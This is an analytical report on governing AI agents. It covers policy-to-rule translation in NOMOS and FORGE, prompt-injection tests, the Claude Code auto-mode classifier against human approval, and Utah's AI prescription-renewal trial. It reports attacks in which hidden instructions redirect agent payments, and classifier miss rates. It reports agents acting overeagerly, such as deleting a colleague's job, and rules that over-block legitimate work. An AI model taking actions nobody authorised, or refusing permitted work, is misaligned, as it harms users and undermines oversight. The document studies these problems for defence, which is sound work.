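A physical action can also go wrong after a rule has allowed it to start. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* reports 1,000 simulated trials in which a governance layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised robot actions. Rival systems that checked actions in advance did equally well, but they detected none of the violations that arose when conditions changed during a task. The governance layer, which also monitored actions as they happened, detected 61.3 per cent of these. It reduced the share of trials in which the robot continued unsafely from 100 to 22.2 per cent.

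### How a sentence becomes a rule

Yu and colleagues at the company Corners built NOMOS to translate written policies into rules that software can apply to an agent's actions. For example, one airline policy in τ²-bench is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." An engineer first lists the conditions that software can check, such as whether a reservation is in basic economy. A language model then proposes which condition should apply to which of the agent's tools. It does this five times, and NOMOS keeps the proposals that win a majority. Finally, NOMOS checks that each rule can work, for example that the tool exists and receives the reservation number that the condition needs.

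The resulting rule blocks the tool for changing flights whenever the reservation is in basic economy. But the airline's policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights, and the agent uses the same tool for both kinds of change. The rule therefore blocks upgrades that the policy allows.

Yu and colleagues found the mistake by checking which actions the rules would have refused in runs that had succeeded without them. This rule accounted for 15 of the refusals, 14 of them in one task, and all 15 concerned only a change of cabin. At least four were plainly wrong. In the other 11, a second language model that reviewed the refusals had different objections, such as how the agent had presented the price. The team's hand-written rules for counting violations contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The mistake also added ten cabin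 changes to the unguarded agent's violations, which raised its violation rate from 63.5 to 66.3 per cent.

In practice, the airline's policy forbade upgrades because of three separate choices, though nobody had decided to forbid them. An engineer chose the available conditions, a language model matched one of them to a sentence, and whoever designed the booking tool had combined two kinds of change.

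The obvious remedy is to add an exception, but where it goes depends on how the system resolves conflicts between rules. In FORGE, a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it, and the organisation's default applies if no rule covers the case. A new rule allowing cabin changes would therefore have no effect. The policy's author would have to narrow the prohibition so that it blocks changes to basic-economy reservations unless the cabin is the only thing changing. This approach is predictable and errs towards refusal. FORGE's guarantees also assume that the policy expresses what its author wanted, so FORGE would enforce the faulty airline rule exactly as written.

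Some rules can reasonably be read in more than one way. The airline requires the agent to list the details of an action and get a yes from the customer. A yes to three changes announced together could permit all three or only the next one. NOMOS requires a new yes for each change. On the looser reading, the unguarded agent's violation rate falls from 66.3 to 36.8 per cent, so almost half of the apparent violations depend on how this clause is read. The violation count also leaves out the duty to list the details, because the team could not find a way for a program to check it.

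Other translations do not work. A retail instruction to identify the customer before doing anything else became a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools that identify customers. NOMOS caught and repaired this error automatically. In a trial with a telecom company's rules, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. That rule passed the automatic checks, and the team found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. When the researchers switched off all the automatic checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

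A rule that runs but means the wrong thing is harder to notice. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a language model translated legal text into code, and three of the four translations that the researchers accepted contained silent errors of meaning. Four translations is a very small sample, but the telecom example shows the same problem.

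Kaptein and colleagues suggest that compliance officers change the rules by filling in templates instead of writing code, for instance to choose which actions need approval. A new policy would first run in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. The log would also show which version of the policy was in force at each step, because a policy change affects every agent at once.

The NOMOS banking test shows why it matters who has the authority to change the rules. Yu and colleagues wrote the bank's policy themselves, and their first version required the customer to confirm each change separately. The test tasks contained only one instruction from the customer, so this requirement blocked legitimate work, and the team replaced it with a weaker one. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but at a real bank, an engineer who removed a confirmation step because it blocked too many payments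 would be making a decision about customers' money.

### Violations prevented and work refused

The effect of rules on useful work varied widely between tests. In the table, the banking figures for violations come from runs with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The figures for completed work come from runs without an attack.

| Test | Violations without rules | Violations with rules | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
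|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, safe and hazardous tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 0–79% of hazardous tasks carried out, depending on category | 0% | 58.6% of safe tasks | 54.3% of safe tasks |
| Airline service (Yu and colleagues) | 66.3% of changes to records | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail service (Yu and colleagues) | 30.8% of changes to records | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Banking (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% of attacks succeeded | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |

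Rules can help an agent complete its tasks. In the airline test, a forbidden change usually made the task fail, and when the guardrail refused the change, the agent could try something else. The gain in the success rate on single runs could be due to chance, but the gain in the share of tasks that succeeded two, three or four times in a row was statistically significant. The guarded agent also made fewer changes, 116 compared with 353 for the unguarded agent. In the retail test, both agents made about the same number of changes, so making fewer changes cannot explain the fall in violations there.

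Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 were of two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. It found candidate rules in only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. The hand-written rules for counting violations also missed all 21 at first. After an audit found the gap, the team added the two clauses to the counting rules, and the measured violation rate with the guardrail rose from 3.3 to 6.9 per cent.

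The main banking rule allowed payments only to people the customer had named or had paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacks, the agent followed the hidden instructions and paid someone else the customer had paid before, which the rule allowed. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only on the bill.

In tests on the workplace chat service Slack, the conflict was much worse. Correcting one rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent. Many legitimate requests required the agent to act on something it had just read, which is also how the attacks worked. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the general trade-off: a sound deterministic rule catches every violation of the policy it enforces, but it may also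 block legitimate behaviour.

Sapien tries to reduce this drawback by writing a new policy for each request. Tiffany and colleagues report that their agents completed almost as many tasks as unrestricted ones. Even if an attacker had taken complete control of the agent, the policies would have ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of the attacks in AgentDojo, the set of tests that also supplied the banking and Slack tasks. On the longer tasks of another benchmark, Toolathlon, they would have ruled out 62 to 85 per cent, about twice as many as a list of permitted tools. However, a language model writes each policy without human review, and a vague request produces a broad policy. An attacker could also persuade the agent to stop working, which breaks no rule.

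### Norms that call for judgement

Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. Otherwise the engine could allow an action on Monday and block an identical one on Tuesday, and an auditor could not reproduce either decision. This is a good reason to use a written rule for a spending limit, but a weaker one for a law that requires "reasonable" or "fair" treatment.

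*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that legislators often choose such words deliberately, to let courts decide cases in which a precise rule would give an unjust result. The paper argues that nobody can break these terms down into well-defined factors. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who called this feature of law its open texture. A legal term has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by doubtful cases that the text alone does not decide.

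A company can always replace a vague word in a law with a number. Suppose the law requires a shop to accept returns within a "reasonable" time, and the shop's guardrail allows 30 days. Every customer then gets a consistent answer, but refusing a customer who spent those 30 days in hospital may be unlawful. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule system, warns that determinism "is not the same as correctness".

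Language models can make vague norms even cruder when they turn them into rules. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules for AgentSpec, it turned a warning about pouring liquids unsafely into a ban on all pouring, even to water a houseplant. It also made mistakes with precise norms. For example, a traffic law limits speed to 30 km/h in fog or rain, but the model's rule applied only in the fast lane. The model's rules prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

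A language model can also make judgements while the agent is working. Sapien asks one narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. In the airline test, a model that read the whole conversation before each change did about as well as NOMOS's fixed rules, but the average simulation took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. The fixed rules took about three microseconds per decision.

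Such judges also make plain errors. Yu and colleagues compared their hand-written rules with the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 159 actions, and the two disagreed on 77. In 30 of those cases the model got the facts wrong, for instance by treating bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation period. But 43 of the disagreements were about interpretation, mostly over what counts as the customer's confirmation, and a rule's interpretation isn't necessarily right because the rule is deterministic. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests treating different verdicts from many reasonable interpretations as a sign that a rule is under-specified. A company could then rewrite the rule or send the disputed cases to a person.

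The framework of Kaptein and colleagues allows for this by treating a call to a judging model or a person's approval as one more step in the path. The deterministic policy then checks whether that step is there. An auditor can confirm that the engine acted on the recorded verdict, even though nobody can recalculate the verdict. The final check therefore has to be deterministic, but the whole decision does not. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar limit from its own tests, in which deterministic checks helped only where recorded facts were enough to determine whether an action was allowed.

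*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes writing both precise rules and broad standards into the same contract. In its example, an agent may buy tickets only on instructions it receives when it calls home, and the contract also requires it to behave as a "good agent". The precise rule determines what the agent may do at the time. The parties can add an automatic evaluator that applies the broader standard and refers doubtful purchases to a responsible person. If the parties later disagree about their rights, the natural-language wording prevails unless they have agreed otherwise, so an agent could follow the executable rule exactly and still have broken the contract.

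This arrangement gives the parties a quick answer without making the software the final authority on what "good" means. It also creates work for the responsible person. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a fleet of agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer under time pressure may approve requests without really checking them.

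## Human oversight: permission prompts and automatic review in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows what happens when people have to approve an agent's requests all day. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A command may run a harmless test or delete a database. Until August 2026, the agent asked for permission by default. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that it could read the project's files freely but needed the user's explicit approval to edit a file or run a command.

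In March 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of "auto mode", in which a Claude model acting as a classifier decides whether a risky action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between approving every action manually and turning off all checks. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans, and version 2.1.283 later extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic defends the change as both safer and more convenient, because in its tests the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

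### Approval fatigue

Asking users to approve Claude Code's actions was a sensible design, because most of them are developers who can usually read a shell command and judge its risk. But Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, with people paying less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The company's first remedy was a computing sandbox that let the agent change files only in its project folder and cut it off from the network by default. With these limits in place, Claude Code asked for permission 84 per cent less often. However, many tasks need the network, and users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

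Many users found their own ways to avoid permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

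*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often prompts work, but they suggest that people who approve a prompt often don't know what they are agreeing to.

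Users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier data and 97 per cent in the August figures. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users approve prompts out of habit. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, since a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless.

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, against 3 per cent of single actions. Part of the gap probably has nothing to do with safety, because a developer may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem. But a plan also gives the user more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval designs across products, ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things an agent can show, and the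 raw command on a single line, which most products show, as the least informative.

### What the classifier sees and what it blocks

Auto mode sends only some actions to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read or search run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, which developers can review and undo with version control. The user's permission rules apply first, but auto mode suspends any that would let the agent run arbitrary code. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

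The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions because a web page or file might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. Giving the classifier everything made it worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

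The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security (for instance by turning off logging), acting on code or credentials that the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review on shared systems. By default, the classifier treats only the project's own repository (its files and their history) as trusted, but an organisation can add its other systems.

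A dangerous action may be fine if the user asked for it, so the classifier also has to check whether the user authorised it. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, since the job might belong to a colleague. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, because the agent was trying to help. The classifier is tuned mainly to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, but it can block a dangerous action whatever the agent's reason.

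When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. It may find one or ask the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running unattended. The August version of the classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

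### Error rates in the first version

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first has flagged. Anthropic tested both on three sets of actions. The last column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated here from the published rates and sample sizes, for the full system's error rate.

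| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3–0.5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% | 9–30% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4–7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but also lets through roughly one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic accepted these misses because constant false blocks would have brought back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to end.

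Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be below one in ten or close to one in three, and two more misses would have raised the published figure by almost four percentage points. Anthropic would need around 600 cases to narrow this range to about three points either side of the estimate. Such cases are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in real work and somebody has to notice. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits harm that nobody noticed, and the range doesn't account for this bias.

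In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Anthropic called the 17 per cent miss rate "the honest number". It considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who had approved each action carefully.

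Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is effective. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one block. Gusto could therefore see this many blocks even if the classifier stopped nothing dangerous there.

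### The August 2026 study

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

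The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also published how often one caught what the other let through, which is enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
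| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier would have blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people refused, so even the attentive testers would have lost little by relying on it for clearly dangerous commands. Requiring a tester's approval as a second check would have added little, since people refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Both together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

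People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This fits approval fatigue well, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

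Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the August classifier refused, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The post also omits the number of different dangerous commands. If there were only a few, the result is still good evidence about 1,053 people, but much weaker evidence about the classifier, because it would have been tested on the same commands repeatedly.

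### How experienced users supervise

Before auto mode existed, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had found that people change how they supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work from the moment the agent starts until it stops.)

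Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because what matters is whether people are in a position to intervene. Other explanations are possible. People who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it, and experienced users may give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

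The interruptions also seem to have had little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found a similar pattern. Sixty-five per cent said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

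Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic later described this supervision as fallible because users have to be attentive and skilled enough to notice when the agent goes off course, which is harder when they run several agents at once.

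Claude Code can help with oversight by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments.

### Where to put the human decision

There are several ways to use a person's limited attention, and a company can combine them.

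| Arrangement | What the person judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | One command or edit before it happens | Attention falls as requests accumulate |
| Approve the plan | The intended steps before work begins | The agent may meet something the plan didn't foresee |
| Review samples | Finished actions taken from a log | Any harm has already happened, and the sample may miss it |
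| Intervene on an alarm | Actions or sessions that software flags | A danger that the software misses raises no alarm |

Suppose an agent needs 200 actions to move a shop's customer records to a new database. A developer who approves each action makes 200 decisions, many about trivial commands. If the agent first presents an eight-step plan, the developer can see that the seventh step deletes the old database and ask the agent to keep it for a month. But reviewing the plan doesn't help if the disk fills up during the third step and the agent deletes backups to make room. A classifier might catch that deletion because nobody asked for it.

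As with the shop's refunds, a small random sample would probably miss a single bad action. Sampling is more useful for checking the classifier. A company that regularly examines a sample of the actions the classifier allowed can estimate the miss rate in its own work instead of relying on Anthropic's 52 cases. Few developers seem to keep the records this requires. Only 20 per cent of those Wu and colleagues surveyed log or audit their agents' actions.

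Auto mode's return to manual approval works as an alarm. Twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average at the March error rate, so an alarm should usually mean something unusual is happening, though it might be harmless. For example, if the classifier is wrong about one of the company's systems, it may block the same legitimate step three times in a row.

People also have to respond well when a system flags an action, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a Claude model allowed eight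 actions automatically and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. This group approved 46 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw every request. The difference may well be chance, but this short session gives no sign that fewer prompts led to better decisions.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the agent was working. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group asked to approve each action. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey were more selective about when they wanted to be asked. Sixty-five per cent wanted the agent to check in before it changed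 critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent when their instructions were ambiguous.

### Objections and outside evidence

The company that sells Claude Code commissioned the study that favours its new default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he also points to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands that got through and asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

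Anthropic also commissioned tests from outside organisations. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent, and the improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode adds protection, because only 0.09 per cent of the attempts succeeded against the same models with no permission checks.

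Nobody appears to have repeated the August study independently. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which describes itself as the first independent evaluation of auto mode, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic reported in March, but it used tasks that were deliberately ambiguous about what was authorised. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares auto mode with other approval systems, but it uses GPT-5.6-luna as auto mode's classifier, so it doesn't test the version Anthropic's customers use.

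Yan's experiment is the closest to a replication of the human half of Anthropic's study. Participants asked to approve each action blocked about 60 per cent of the excessive ones, compared with 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Their conditions were easier, because the prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were excessive, and the session lasted about eleven minutes. The excessive actions were also milder than destructive commands, and reasonable people might want some of them. The two rates are therefore compatible, and they suggest that the 13.6 per cent rate depends heavily on long runs of routine, technical prompts and isn't a fixed limit on human attention.

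Another objection is that Anthropic's testers weren't protecting their own work. They had no customers to lose, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Anthropic also has evidence from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and a language model graded the harm. Also, if auto mode's sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, its rate would look lower even if it were no safer.

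Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about their own projects, many of which involve confidential code or sensitive data. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of those who did not). This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents, although the gap remained after adjusting for how much people used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest that real stakes are not enough to keep people attentive.

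Developers doing real work know which database is live and what "clean up" was supposed to mean. The study removed this advantage, because testers in an invented project know no more about it than the classifier does. Such knowledge hardly mattered for the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. It matters a great deal for overeager actions, where the classifier usually errs by misjudging what the user agreed to. Anthropic's strongest comparison between people and the classifier therefore covers the easier kind of danger. The only evidence on the harder kind is the 52 cases, which have no human score for comparison.

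Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier. Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that in March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whichever model the user had chosen. Two models from the same developer may share blind spots, for example about which systems count as important. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier keeps them from influencing its decision, but it doesn't help if both models misinterpret the user in the same way. *Shall We Approve?* shows that a different company's model can do the checking, but nobody seems to have properly tested whether it would make fewer of the same mistakes.

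Automatic review also makes it less clear who is responsible. If the agent deletes a table of customer orders after a permission prompt, the developer who approved the command had at least seen it. In auto mode, the developer may never have seen the command, a manager may have chosen the mode for the whole team, and Anthropic wrote the blocking rules and set the default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so users have to recognise these changes in advance while using a mode designed to let them stop watching.

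One reply is that the old arrangement assigned responsibility unfairly. Gaube and colleagues' warning about holding people responsible for harm they can't prevent applies fairly well to a developer on the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. That is a good reason to stop blaming the developer, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the deleted table. To work that out, a company would need to know who turned auto mode on, which rules were in force and what the classifier decided. But most of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey keep no log of their agents' actions.

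## Regulatory sandboxes: Utah's prescription trial and the European Union's rules

Anthropic decided on its own when software could replace a developer's approval in Claude Code. A company normally can't make the same decision about a doctor's approval, because the law reserves prescribing for licensed people. Utah temporarily allowed the health technology company Doctronic to have an AI system renew prescriptions. State officials set the conditions, received monthly reports and could end the trial at any time.

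The European Union also has regulatory sandboxes for AI, but they mainly help companies prepare a system for sale. Utah's trial used its AI system on real patients' prescriptions from the start.

### The rules that Utah relaxed

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can grant a "regulatory mitigation" agreement, which suspends specific rules for a limited time so a company can test an AI product and the state can collect data. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*, earlier agreements covered ElizaChat's mental-health app for teenagers and Dentacor's software for diagnosing certain dental conditions.

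The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed contract, despite its title, with signatures dated 23 and 24 October 2025. It ran for 12 months, and Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to 12 more months.

Utah normally treats authorising a prescription without a licence as unlawful conduct. Under the contract, the state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic's renewals. It also agreed not to discipline doctors who merely lend their names to the renewals and have no contact with the patient. Doctronic was also exempt from some telehealth duties, such as creating medical records for these patients and giving them access to those records.

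The contract left privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws in force, along with federal law, which a state has no power to waive. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* quotes Zach Boyd, who directs the Utah office, telling Politico that the state would "just take care of our side". The trial therefore depended partly on the FDA's restraint, and the agency could change its mind.

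### How a renewal worked

Patients in Utah opened an account, proved their identity through an outside verification company and photographed an old prescription label or pill bottle. The software read the name, drug and dose, then checked them against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If Surescripts showed a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor licensed in Utah took over.

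Otherwise the AI system asked the questions a careful doctor would ask, covering the condition, whether the drug was working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests due. The system could then approve a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It could not start a new drug or change a dose. Doctronic charged $4 for each renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

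Patients could ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists could see that a renewal came from an AI system and could refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The contract listed 192 drugs and combinations. Most treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, depression and asthma, but the list also included contraceptives, vitamins and ordinary painkillers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list excluded controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

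### Doctors' review in three phases

Doctronic's plan, which forms part of the contract, reduced the doctors' role as the number of patients grew.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it went to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the system had made it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review |

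Becker's Hospital Review describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the contract sets it at 250 patients in total. The state also required Doctronic to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase. The contract doesn't define "consistent". It lists measures, such as how often doctors agreed with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

A first phase with no errors would reveal little about rare mistakes, as with small samples of chatbot conversations. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a dangerous error and each patient made one request, doctors would have a 78 per cent chance of finding no such error among 250 patients, and a 29 per cent chance after 1,250 patients.

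In phase two, a doctor might discover a bad renewal only after the patient had collected the pills. In phase three, most renewals would get no review, and a 5 per cent sample would on average miss 19 out of 20 dangerous ones. Under the plan, a language model would also check every conversation, which might find more. The safety of the arrangement would then depend, as in Claude Code, on how often the automatic check was wrong, and the contract sets no limit on that error rate either.

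The plan also describes regular updates to the system and the use of clinical outcomes in training. The contract confines Doctronic to the service described in its plan, but it does not require an updated system to go back to phase one. The system that doctors checked on the first 250 patients could therefore differ from the one that later worked mostly alone. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in the journal JAMA Health Forum of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without facing the original level of scrutiny.

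### What Doctronic had to report and who was liable

Each month Doctronic had to tell the state how many requests the system had accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor had reviewed, and how often the doctors and the system agreed. The monthly reports also had to cover complaints and the doctors' observations, and include anonymised extracts from a random sample of cases. A final report, due within 30 days of the trial's end, had to list any harm to users and any lawsuits.

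Doctronic also had to report adverse health outcomes, but only those "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient hospitalized with a bleed may never think to tell the website that renewed the prescription. Patients were given a way to complain directly to the state before each request, but this helps only if they suspect the renewal caused the problem.

The contract preserved every patient's right to sue Doctronic and required the company to protect the two state agencies from claims. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a doctor.

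But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 unless a patient had paid for more than 50 renewals in six months.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found these clauses when it reviewed the trial, and in May 2026 it proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. Later state slides list updated terms that clarify liability among the improvements to the trial. For the first months, however, the contract would have given an injured patient a right to sue that the terms seemed to deny. Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for errors.

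A doctor who carelessly renews a prescription risks being sued and, separately, losing their licence through professional discipline. Doctronic's AI system had no licence, and Utah removed the risk to the licences of the doctors named on its renewals.

### The first results

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted an update on its web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors disagreed with the system, Doctronic rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

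In the first five months, according to TechTarget, the system recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and passed the other 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other six or seven. They considered 19 of the 28 referrals appropriate and nine overcautious.

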